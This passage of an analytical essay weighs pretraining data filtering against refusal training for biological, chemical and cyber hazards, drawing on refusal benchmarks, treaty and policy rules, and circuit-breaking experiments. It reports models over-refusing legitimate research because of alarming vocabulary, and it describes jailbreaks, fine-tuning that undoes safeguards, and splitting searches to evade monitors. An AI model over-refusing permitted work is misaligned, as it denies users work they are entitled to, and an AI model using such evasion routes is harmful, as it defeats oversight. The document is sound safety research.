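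Testing the filtered models would then require both unsafe and safe requests. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) introduces a refusal benchmark meant to separate the most dangerous biological information from the rest of biology. It scores models on both refusing unsafe requests and permitting safe ones, across three levels of risk (SecureBio, *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*). If the filtered models answered more of the high-risk requests than the unfiltered model did, that would be the first direct support for the ignorance objection from a weapons filter. If they refused the high-risk requests but also refused more of the safe ones, they would probably be reacting to unfamiliar words. If Premise 2 is right, they would do about as well as the unfiltered model at both refusing unsafe requests and permitting safe ones.

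## Requests that general knowledge cannot sort

Premise 2 of the reply fails when two requests look the same to someone with concept-level knowledge but only one is hazardous. For example, two customers each give a locksmith a row of numbers and ask for a matching key. One key will open a garden shed, and the other will open every office in a building. Someone who only knows what keys are can't tell the requests apart. A locksmith who knows the building's numbering system can, but still can't tell whether the second customer is the building's manager.

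A concept-only model, which has concept-level knowledge but no operational knowledge, has to treat both requests in such a pair alike. It can answer both and miss the hazardous one, or refuse both and wrongly refuse the harmless one. Refusing at random produces some of each error. One way to measure whether a model can tell the requests apart is to subtract its refusal rate on the harmless requests from its rate on the hazardous ones. The difference is zero for any model that relies only on what the two requests have in common, however strict the model is.

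Whether a model should refuse or answer requests it cannot tell apart depends on how common each kind is. If n harmless requests arrive for every hazardous one, then by the rule given earlier, the model should refuse them all only when answering a hazardous request is more than n times as bad as refusing a harmless one.

Pairs like this come up in at least four situations:

| Situation | Hazardous request | Harmless request | What separates them |
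|---|---|---|---|
| A change with no stated effect | Alter a microbe in a way that happens to help it spread | Alter the same microbe in a way that happens to weaken it | What the change does |
| A routine step | Purify a protein in order to poison someone | Purify a protein in order to make a medicine | What the product is for |
| An attached file | Produce the protein in this file, which is a toxin | Produce the protein in this file, which is an enzyme for laundry detergent | What the file contains |
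| A question of detail | Explain how a disease spreads, in enough detail to spread it | Explain how a disease spreads, in enough detail to follow the news | How much the answer gives away |

### Rules by name and rules by effect

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which bans chemical weapons, contains rules of both types. Its three schedules list toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients for making them) so that inspectors know what to verify. But the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons", according to the *Annex on Chemicals* from OPCW, the organization that implements the treaty. The treaty text, which India's national authority NACWC reproduces, defines a toxic chemical by its effect, as any chemical that can cause death, temporary incapacitation or permanent harm through its action on life processes, whatever its origin. Purpose and quantity determine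 whether a toxic chemical counts as a weapon. A chemical intended as a weapon counts even if no schedule lists it, as WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025) explains for students.

A model can learn the schedules without learning how to make anything on them, because a list of names contains no methods. But using the list is harder than learning it. Some entries name a single chemical, while others cover a whole family through a general formula, as OPCW's *Science For Diplomats Annex on Chemicals* (2019) shows. Placing a compound in a family requires comparing its structure with the formula, which takes ordinary chemistry but no knowledge of weapons. The list is also long and it changes. NACWC's *Handbook on Chemicals* covers 2,236 scheduled chemicals that member states had declared by the end of 2023, including 84 newly added to Schedule 1. A developer would probably do better to give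 the model a lookup tool than to rely on what it remembers from pretraining.

Even Schedule 1 depends on judgments about chemicals' effects. Under the guidelines in the *Annex on Chemicals*, one reason to add a chemical is that its structure closely resembles a listed chemical's and experts can expect it to have comparable properties. Someone has to predict those properties before the chemical is listed, and a model that knows only the listed names can't do that.

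In biology, US policy has recently moved from naming agents toward describing the effects of research. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on July 20, replaced the 2024 policy on dual-use research. It prohibits federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that seeks, achieves or substantially risks any of seven outcomes. These include making a biological agent more harmful, easier to spread or resistant to treatment, and recreating an extinct one. The Federal Select Agent Program's separate regulations still apply to listed agents and toxins. Funding agencies have until November 17, 2026 to issue guidance to research institutions. Research that an earlier executive order suspended stays suspended until the agencies have issued this guidance and set up the new reviews.

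The seven outcomes are concept-level descriptions that a newspaper reader could understand, so a concept-only model can recognize a request that states one of them. Recognition is harder when a request describes a change but not its effect. The policy requires independent review of research with the "potential" for one of the outcomes. Research has that potential if people with relevant expertise would expect the outcome with a non-trivial likelihood, but not if they would consider it possible but highly unlikely. Making that prediction takes expertise that knowledge of the policy doesn't provide.

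Experts also find these requests hard to sort. Institutions that propose such research must set up a review group of at least five people with relevant expertise, and the independent body then has about 90 days to make its recommendation. In 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese-language article on the policy dispute, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long argued for stricter oversight, says the policy could turn out either too lax or too strict in practice. The article also reports that 40 projects suspended in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them related to tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. If the critics are right about these projects, the government has made the equivalent of false refusals despite having access to experts.

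A model with only general knowledge would recognize a request to modify a pathogen, but not whether the change is dangerous. Most such requests are ordinary microbiology, so a model that answers them all will usually be right, but it will also answer the few dangerous ones. A developer could instead train the model to refuse every request to modify a pathogen, but it would then refuse legitimate requests across much of medical research.

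A researcher can have a good purpose and still propose a dangerous change, so asking about the user's purpose is of limited help. The policy covers such cases by requiring researchers to stop and report a project that unexpectedly meets the definition, and they can lose their funding if they fail to recognize it. It is more useful to ask what the user expects the change to do, because an honest expert can often make the prediction that the model couldn't.

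The policy covers laboratories, and it doesn't prohibit purely computational research unless a foreign entity of concern is involved. A developer who trained a model to refuse all work toward the seven outcomes would therefore apply a stricter rule than the government does.

### Routine steps with no stated purpose

Laboratories routinely purify proteins, dry solvents and grow larger batches of cells. A request for help with one of these steps may contain no hint of what comes next. A concept-only model would treat it as ordinary laboratory work and answer. This is the right policy when harmless requests outnumber hazardous ones by many thousands to one, but it means the model also answers the hazardous ones.

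Operational knowledge helps with only some of these requests. An expert may know that a particular combination of materials has few ordinary uses. But if the request names only common materials, or none, the expert is as uncertain as the model, and filtering out operational knowledge has removed nothing that would have helped.

Asking about purpose helps most with these requests, because purpose is the missing fact. The Chemical Weapons Convention also considers purpose, permitting a toxic chemical if it is for a permitted purpose and in a quantity consistent with that purpose. A model could therefore ask about the amount too. Judging whether an amount fits a purpose can take technical knowledge, but a large mismatch, such as an industrial drum for a school demonstration, is obvious without it. Both questions rely on honest answers, which the model cannot check.

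### Hazards inside a file

Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues (2026), in *BioSecBench-Refusal*, tested requests that only a reader who understands the attached data would recognize as dangerous. Fourteen specialists wrote 46 "Red-Team" tasks and 61 "Routine" tasks. The Red-Team tasks are fictional but realistic, and the hazard is in an attachment such as a genetic sequence or a protein structure. In one, the user asks for help producing the protein in a file, and that protein is a toxin. The Routine tasks come from published research and often contain alarming words. One asks for small proteins that would bind to a snake toxin, as someone developing an antivenom might.

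Each of 16 combinations of a model and a harness (the software that lets the model open files and use tools) was run three times on each task. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the legitimate Routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous Red-Team tasks. Nearly every combination refused more of the Routine tasks than of the Red-Team tasks.

The Red-Team and Routine tasks are not matched pairs, so a model that judged by subject alone would not necessarily have a gap near zero. The specialists wrote the Red-Team tasks to avoid obvious warning words, while many Routine tasks contain words like "pathogen", so a system that reacts to vocabulary will do worse than chance. The combinations that refused more Routine tasks also refused more Red-Team tasks (a correlation of 0.91), and Wintermute and colleagues conclude that surface wording triggered both kinds of refusal. Half of the combinations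 use Anthropic models, so there are fewer than 16 independent cases, but the negative gap supports the same conclusion.

Most of the refusals came from filters that each provider runs, which can block a request before the model processes it. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of Routine tasks, while the model declined only 4%. High refusal rates in this test are therefore poor evidence about a model's knowledge.

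Wintermute and colleagues also asked the models to judge whether each task should be accepted, without performing it. GPT-5.5 and Grok correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6% of Red-Team tasks when judging them, compared with 13% when asked to perform them. The researchers call these estimates preliminary because the provider filters left few cases for the models to decide.

The improvement also came with more false refusals. In one setup, GPT-5.5 rejected 20% of Routine tasks when asked to judge them, about five times its rate when asked to do them. The comparison slightly understates the model's performance, since a Red-Team refusal counted as correct only if its reason matched a human reviewer's. Still, asking for a judgment seems to have made the model more cautious without clearly making it better at telling Routine and Red-Team tasks apart.

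These large commercial models have broad scientific knowledge and tools for analyzing files, but they often failed to notice the hidden hazards. Operational knowledge helps only if the model opens the file and looks for danger. A filtered model might not recognize a hazard even if it looked, so filtering gives up a possible benefit, though current models don't provide that benefit reliably.

A concept-only model would detect that someone wants a protein made and has attached a file. It would usually answer, and so would miss a request for a dangerous protein. An honest user might not know the protein is dangerous, for example if a colleague supplied the file, so their answer to a question about purpose could be truthful but misleading. A separate program could instead compare the sequence with those of known hazards. Wintermute and colleagues mention screening DNA orders as another layer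 of protection, and a chatbot could run a similar check on attachments without learning the underlying biology. Such a check works much like a rule that names specific hazards, so it may miss a new one.

Code is easier in one respect, because a filter against software exploits would leave general programming in the retain domain. The model could still see that a short program copies passwords and sends them to a stranger. It would have more trouble when the danger depends on a specific flaw in another program, because the filter would have removed descriptions of such flaws. Documents can pose the same problem. For example, a reader who doesn't know a museum's alarm system could read a memo listing its maintenance dates without realizing that the alarm is off on one of those nights.

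### How much detail to give

On some subjects, a model may give a general explanation but not a method. Recognizing the subject is therefore not enough, and the model has to judge whether its own draft gives a method.

*SoSBench* uses a language model to judge answers to harmful scientific requests, with written instructions to consider whether an answer materially increases the user's ability to cause harm. A refusal passes, and it may include high-level guidance that reduces risk and contains nothing operational. Direct compliance fails even when the answer is only partly correct or is presented as educational.

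To choose the judge, the researchers labeled answers from six models by hand, starting with a sample of 1,200 and discarding those they were unsure about. They then compared several automatic judges with their own labels:

| Judge | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 44.2% |
| WildGuard, a safety classifier | 62.0% |
| A search for stock refusal phrases | 63.8% |
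| LlamaGuard, a safety classifier | 84.9% |
| GPT-5 with the written standard | 85.2% |

LlamaGuard did about as well as GPT-5, although the version named elsewhere in *SoSBench* has only 8 billion parameters. Judging whether a draft is too detailed may therefore require little technical knowledge, at least in clear cases. But the discarded answers probably included many for which the judgment depended entirely on the level of detail, and even the best judge disagreed with the human labels about one time in seven.

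A model that knows only general concepts can judge a draft partly by its form. It needs no chemistry to see that a draft about a weapon is too detailed if it contains numbered steps with quantities. It can't tell when a plain-looking sentence supplies the one fact the user was missing, but it knows few such facts, so it is more likely to be too cautious. It might refuse the whole subject, or leave out harmless detail because it can't tell which details matter. It becomes more likely to miss a weapons request when a user asks it to summarize a technical paper, because the paper supplies the details the model lacks.

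Asking users why they want information can show how much detail they need, but not how much is safe to give. For example, a student and a toxicologist may both have good reasons for asking but need very different amounts of detail.

### Missing knowledge or missing training

Almost all the models in these tests are unfiltered as far as anyone has reported, so their failures don't automatically support the ignorance objection. *SoSBench* provides the most evidence about why they fail. It contains 3,000 harmful prompts, 500 in each of six subjects, based on hazards in government and international regulations. A language model wrote most of the prompts, with instructions to make them look harmless to a general reader but recognizable to an expert. The researchers dropped terms for which none of three small models with weak safety training ever gave a harmful answer, so the remaining prompts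 are more likely to get past such training.

They also had GPT-4.1 rate how much knowledge each prompt requires:

| Knowledge required | To understand the prompt | To answer it |
|---|---|---|
| That of a general audience | 28.0% | 8.9% |
| Some knowledge of the field | 62.2% | 34.3% |
| Professional or graduate level | 9.8% | 56.8% |

These ratings partly support premise 2. More than half of the prompts take expert knowledge to answer, but only a tenth take expert knowledge to understand. But a general audience would not understand 72% of them. Most of these are in the middle row, where the prompt refers to the hazard by a technical term, formula or code. A reader could recognize the hazard with a glossary that matched these terms to everyday names, without learning any methods. Concept-level knowledge therefore has to include technical vocabulary that most newspaper readers lack, and a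 filter based on a word list is likely to remove the documents that teach it.

The 26 general-purpose models gave policy-violating answers to between 10.6% and 87.8% of the prompts. Four comparisons suggest that a lack of knowledge was not the main reason.

GPT-4.1 gave violating answers to 37% of the biology prompts and 85% of the pharmacology prompts. It seems unlikely that the model knows so much less about pharmacology than about biology. *SoSBench* points out that earlier safety tests covered pharmacology less well, which suggests that developers focused their safety training on the subjects that others tested.

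The best evidence comes from running Claude 3.7 Sonnet in two modes. It violated the policy on 42.7% of prompts when it answered directly and on 14.1% when it reasoned first. Reasoning first doesn't give the model any new scientific knowledge, so about two-thirds of its failures in the direct mode came from not using knowledge it already had. The remaining third could have come from either unused or missing knowledge.

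Specialized knowledge doesn't by itself make a model refuse. BioMistral, a model with further training on biomedical text, violated the policy on 91.5% of prompts, more than any of the general-purpose models. *SoSBench* suggests that such training can weaken a model's safety training.

The researchers also removed knowledge from two models by unlearning. In Mixtral, the violation rate on biology prompts fell from 79.2% to 57.2%, while the rate across all subjects fell only from 80.6% to 77.5%. In Zephyr, the rate fell by six points in biology and rose by about three in chemistry, which could easily be chance with 500 prompts. If ignorance made models comply, the violation rate in biology should have risen. But a model that recognizes nothing and answers with nonsense might also score lower, so the lower rates don't show that the unlearned models recognized the hazards.

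Over a third of the *SoSBench* prompts ask for what its researchers call misuse writing, a category that may depend more on general judgment than on science. The collection also has no harmless prompts, so it can't measure false refusals.

### Refusing harmless biology

Tests that include harmless requests give conflicting results. Marshall and colleagues ran the *BioTIER* test on 52 models and found that refusal rates for dangerous biology questions varied by more than 90 percentage points. A handful of models refused almost all the dangerous questions. Most models answered the large majority of benign questions, and the researchers found that models can refuse more strictly in high-risk areas without wrongly refusing more questions elsewhere in biology.

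This looks inconsistent with the rates of up to 74% that Wintermute and colleagues found on legitimate research tasks. But they designed their Routine tasks to resemble dual-use work, and their figures include the providers' filters. Long tasks also give a system more opportunities to refuse. Models may handle most of biology well and make their false refusals near the border between benign and dangerous requests. Paired requests fall near that border, and Marshall and colleagues say the threshold between benign and dangerous information still needs better definition.

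Smaller models may do much worse. DeLeeuw (2026), in *BioRefusalAudit*, tested models of five architectures and found that none cleanly separated benign biology from hazardous biology. Two of them, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Phi-3-mini, flagged 83% to 87% of benign biology as hazardous. Some models refused questions about illegal but biologically non-toxic substances more often than questions about hazardous biology. They may have learned which substances have a bad reputation rather than which have dangerous effects. DeLeeuw did the work over a hackathon weekend and describes the evidence as preliminary.

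None of these tests included a version of the same model with the relevant text filtered out. They show that unfiltered models often rely on wording or reputation even when they have the knowledge to do better. If a developer tried to train a filtered model not to rely on wording or reputation, it would have less knowledge to use instead.

### When authorization decides

Sometimes neither kind of knowledge is enough, as when the vaccine researcher and the impostor send the same words. Similarly, a company may pay a security specialist to break into its server and report the weaknesses. An intruder would take the same steps, and the two differ only in authorization, which is a fact about the user.

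Models currently handle such requests poorly. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned competition in defending computer systems. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them. The rate was 19.5% for a safety-focused model, 10.2% for a frontier model and 6.6% for an open-source one. The models refused 30.5% of prompts that contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of equivalent prompts without them. The difference persisted when users said the work was authorized.

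*Defensive Refusal Bias* calls this vocabulary the dominant predictor of refusal. But the published rates imply that only about 5% of the prompts contained such words, and that those prompts account for roughly one in eight refusals. Something else caused the rest, perhaps the subject of the requests or the actions they described. Teaching models to ignore a few alarming words would therefore not prevent most of these false refusals.

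It is also reasonable for a model to give little weight to a claim of authorization that it can't verify. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging requests by what they ask for instead. It uses five properties:

- how much the answer would contribute to an attack
- how risky that attack would be
- how much the answer would help defenders
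- how often legitimate users are likely to ask for it
- how technically complex the request is

The first two factors correspond roughly to the harm from answering a hazardous request, and the third to the benefit lost by refusing a legitimate one. The fourth helps estimate the probability that the request is hazardous. Technical complexity affects both the harm and the benefit. A model needs technical knowledge to judge several of these factors, so a filter against exploits could make its estimates worse. Even with perfect estimates, the model would give the server's owner and the intruder the same answer to the same request, because the framework can only choose the better policy for everyone who sends it.

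The provider can check who a user is and what they have permission to do before the conversation starts. In September 2026, OpenAI restricted access to the cyber functions of its model GPT-6 Astra. With access controls like these, the model no longer has to infer authorization from the wording of a request. Wintermute and colleagues argue that a chatbot open to everyone and a controlled platform for verified scientists should have different standards for refusal.

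Permission and affiliation matter in biology as well. Wain-Hobson's *Anthropic Park 2* describes reactions to a September 2026 report in which Anthropic gave five examples of biological misuse of its models. People with security or public health backgrounds tended to see danger in the examples, while academics tended to play them down, and one described the work as just basic research. They disagreed even though they all had technical knowledge. Gregory Koblentz, a biodefense scholar, said it was impossible to determine whether the research was related to a state weapons program. To judge that, he would want the researcher's publication record, the institution's affiliations, the funding source and other evidence that the country has an active program.

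## What a missed request costs when the model lacks the details

A filtered model will probably miss some requests that only a reader with operational knowledge would recognize as hazardous. Defenders of filtering can fall back on the reply that these misses do little harm, because a model that lacks the details needed to recognize such a request also lacks the details needed to answer it well. This reply no longer depends on premise 2, but it does depend on premise 3, because the filter must have removed the operational knowledge. It also assumes that the model has no other way to get that knowledge.

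### Four combinations

A model may or may not recognize a hazardous request, and it may or may not be able to help with it:

| | Could help a lot | Could help only a little |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizes the hazard | Can refuse, but a jailbreak gets real help | Can refuse, and a jailbreak gets little |
| Misses the hazard | Gives real help | Gives a vague or wrong answer |

An unfiltered model knows the subject (left column), so its safety depends on recognizing weapons requests and refusing them reliably. According to the fallback reply, filtering moves the model to the right column, where it lacks the details. Filtering may also cause the model to miss some requests it would have recognized, moving them from the top row to the bottom, but these misses do little harm because the model doesn't have the details to give.

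In their medical experiments, Rathi and Radford found that answers from their token-filtered models were about four times less coherent and relevant than those of the unfiltered model, and far less often correct. Someone who relied on them would have learned almost nothing and might have been worse off. Document filtering had a milder effect, so a document-filtered model could still give some help with requests it failed to recognize.

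The reply holds only if recognizing a request takes the same knowledge as answering it, which isn't always true. For example, purifying a protein that happens to be a toxin takes ordinary biochemistry, which the filter is meant to leave in place. The model may lack only the fact that the protein is a toxin, which would have led it to refuse, and can then help as much as an unfiltered model. Such requests stay in the bottom left corner even if the filter works perfectly.

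### Expected harm

The average harm from missed requests is

Expected harm per request = P(hazardous) × P(missed, if hazardous) × M

M is again the harm from a missed request, which depends on how much uplift the answer provides. Filtering may raise the miss rate, but it should lower M. It reduces expected harm if M falls by a larger factor than the miss rate rises.

In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, suppose the unfiltered model has enough operational knowledge to sort the 100 unclear requests perfectly, and its M stays at 9F, where F is the loss from a false refusal. The filtered model can't sort those requests, but suppose it can give only a tenth as much help (another invented number), so its M is 0.9F. Its threshold for refusing rises from 10% to about 53%. Only 30% of the unclear requests are hazardous, so it answers them all.

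| | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous requests | 133 | 133 |
| Missed requests | 8 | 38 |
| Cost of each miss | 9F | 0.9F |
| Harm from misses | 72F | 34.2F |
| Cost of false refusals | 5F | 5F |
| Total cost | 77F | 39.2F |

The filtered model misses nearly five times as many hazardous requests but does less than half the harm. Filtering helps even more against someone with a working jailbreak, who gets an answer whether or not the model recognizes the request. If all 133 hazardous requests used a working jailbreak, the harm would be 1,197F for the unfiltered model and about 120F for the filtered one.

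But the result depends on M being low for nearly every miss. If the filtered model could give full help with five of the 38 requests it misses, those five would cause 45F of harm and the other 33 would cause 29.7F. The total of 74.7F is slightly more than the harm from the unfiltered model's misses. Some of those five could be requests for routine laboratory steps, and others could be requests that include the missing details.

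A missed request can also do harm beyond the help in one answer, because a provider that doesn't know about the request can't investigate the account, and the person can keep asking. This is a reason to use a separate classifier to detect hazardous requests, even if the filtered model can provide few hazardous details.

### The open-book test

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether filtered models could use hazardous information that someone else supplied. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions about 1,000 abstracts from the biology papers they had used to define the forget domain. Each question was meant to have a single answer that experts would know without the abstract, and to be hard for nonexperts without the abstract but trivial with it.

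In the closed-book version of the questions, a model had to rely on what it had learned in training, while in the open-book version, the prompt included the abstract. O'Brien and colleagues report that the filtered model scored near chance on the closed-book version and almost as well as the unfiltered model on the open-book one. They suggest that the remaining gap may exist because the best answers combine supplied information with stored knowledge.

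The filter had therefore removed stored facts but not the ability to read and use such facts in a prompt. That ability comes from general language training, so a filter could hardly remove it without ruining the model. The filtered models withstood fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of hazardous papers, but this resistance offers limited protection because someone who has those papers can paste the relevant one into the prompt.

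However, the test doesn't show how much uplift the filtered model gives. If a question is trivial for a nonexpert who has the abstract, that person doesn't need the model. More worrying uses would be explaining a long paper to someone who can't follow it, or working out why an attempt to reproduce it failed. Those tasks may take background knowledge that the filter removed. If so, the filtered model would fall further behind the unfiltered one than it did in this test.

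The test also didn't measure refusal, because the models had no chat training. A filtered model with refusal training might refuse to discuss the abstract, especially if the abstract states why the microbe is dangerous, as papers on dangerous microbes often do. Supplying it could then restore the model's ability to recognize a dangerous request as well as its ability to help.

Researchers could measure both effects by giving filtered chat models the same requests with and without a relevant document. For each request, they would record whether the model recognized the hazard and whether its answer would help the requester, then count the requests in each of the four combinations. If documents improve answers much more than they improve recognition, the fallback reply fails for requests that come with documents.

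A developer could also apply a stricter threshold to requests with an attached paper, since a model can detect the attachment without understanding it. If the paper raised the harm from a miss back to 9F, the threshold would return to 10%, and the model should refuse the unclear requests again. That would cause more false refusals for people who want help with legitimate papers.

### Circuit breaking

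Some models did resist the open-book questions. O'Brien and colleagues had trained them with circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. The training keeps the model's activations close to the originals on harmless text and pushes them at right angles to the originals on hazardous text. This is meant to erase any information about the hazardous text that a linear probe could have read from the original activations.

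The researchers applied this training to six layers spread through the network. In a second version, they also used latent adversarial training, which means altering the model's activations to provoke the unwanted behavior and training the model to resist it.

Circuit breaking works on supplied text because it disrupts how the model processes the subject, wherever the information comes from. Filtered models with either version of circuit breaking resisted giving the correct answer even when the abstract contained it. In an unfiltered model, circuit breaking reduced the score on closed-book, multiple-choice WMDP-Bio questions to 29.5%, lower than either filter did, according to *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, a model page from EleutherAI, the research group that released the models.

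Circuit breaking is much easier to undo than filtering, though. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on ordinary Wikipedia text and found that circuit breaking quickly stopped working, while the filtered models' scores on the hazardous questions didn't rise. Someone with no hazardous data could therefore remove circuit breaking from a model with public weights, perhaps by accident. Each method partly makes up for the other's weaknesses, but no model resisted a combined attack in which the researchers first fine-tuned it and then supplied the abstract. Users usually can't fine-tune a model that runs only on the provider's servers.

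The combination also gives some indirect evidence about recognition. Circuit breaking can be selective only if a model processes hazardous text differently from other text. The filtered models had read little hazardous text in pretraining, but the researchers could still train them to fail on it without losing much general ability. A model may need only brief exposure to a subject to learn to react to it. But that exposure came from examples of the hazardous text, and the models may have learned to fail on much of technical biology rather than just its dangerous parts.

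Scrambling also can't replace judgment, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker who supplied the same paper would get the same broken answers.

### Search tools

One argument against filtering is that even a perfectly filtered model could use a search tool to find the missing details without the user's help. To prevent that, the developer must train the model not to look for them or use a monitor to stop it. But if this training or monitoring works, it would also protect an unfiltered model, so the filter seems to add nothing.

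O'Brien and colleagues accept that searching can undermine a filter when the harmful information is easy to find. They also cite *Safety Devolution in AI Agents* (Yu and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that language models often behave unsafely when they have retrieval tools. But they argue that a model probably offers limited uplift in these cases, because people could use the search tool themselves.

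This answer works well for a model that finds a page and repeats it, but less well for one that reads fifty papers, resolves their contradictions and adapts the result to the user's equipment. A search engine gives a novice the same papers but not the ability to use them. The answer therefore gets weaker as models get better at research, even if the filter works just as well as before.

Another weakness of the argument against filtering is that it treats the other safeguards as either working or not working. Suppose a monitor stops 95% of the harm from hazardous conversations, and a filter halves the harm from the rest. Together they leave 2.5% of the original harm, compared with 5% for the monitor alone. The filter helps as long as the monitor misses some conversations in which the model can't easily find the details.

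Filtering can also make a monitor's job easier. An unfiltered model may produce a dangerous method from memory in a single answer. A filtered model has to search for it, open documents and reason about unfamiliar material, which gives the monitor more queries and text to examine. The provider can also block certain pages or stop the conversation before the model has worked out the method. This works only if the provider can see the searches, so it doesn't help with a model that someone runs on their own computer. An attacker could also divide the work into searches that each look ordinary.

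The monitor then has to recognize many of the weapons requests, and it may need more technical knowledge than the model it watches. The filtered model could also recognize more of these requests itself by searching for unfamiliar terms before deciding whether to help. It would need training to do this and to reconsider a request after reading the results, since even the large models that Wintermute and colleagues tested often overlooked hazards in files they could have analyzed.

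A filtered model's ability to use supplied information can also help legitimate users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a provider could keep dual-use knowledge in a database that only trusted users can access. A vetted laboratory could then use that knowledge with the filtered model, and the provider wouldn't have to train a second one.

### Working out the missing details

A sufficiently capable model might work out how to make a weapon without having seen a document that describes the method. People developed every existing weapon from more basic knowledge, and a filter that removes the finished method leaves most of that knowledge in the training data. News reports, fiction and ordinary science may also contain fragments that a strong reasoner could piece together. To prevent this by filtering, a developer would have to remove basic science or weaken the model's ability to reason,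 and science and reasoning both have many legitimate uses.

It is easier to reason out a general method than the details that make it work. Someone who understands fermentation could invent sourdough without a recipe, but would probably ruin several loaves before learning how long to leave the dough in a cold kitchen. In biology and chemistry, many such details come from experiments, and a model that can't run them has to guess. In software, a model with access to a computer can test a guess in seconds, so a filter against exploits may lose its effect sooner than one against laboratory protocols.

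In Rathi and Radford's 2026 experiments, the gap between filtered and unfiltered models in predicting medical text widened as the models grew from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. That is some evidence against the idea that larger models will fill in what a filter removes. But the larger models also trained on more text, so the unfiltered ones had more medicine to learn from, which would widen the gap even if the filtered models were getting better at inferring what was missing. The models were also far too small to show what a current model could derive through long reasoning. A more direct test would filter a harmless technical subject out of a large reasoning model's training data, then ask the model to reconstruct methods from that subject without a search tool.

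These results measure how much help a model can give, so they are only indirect evidence about recognition. A model that can work out how to make something dangerous can probably also work out that it is dangerous, so better reasoning could improve both abilities. In *SoSBench*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet violated the policy less often when it reasoned first. But a model can reason only about how to complete a task and never consider what the result could do. Refusal training for a filtered model that reasons well would have to include examples in which the danger becomes clear only partway through the work and the model stops at that point.
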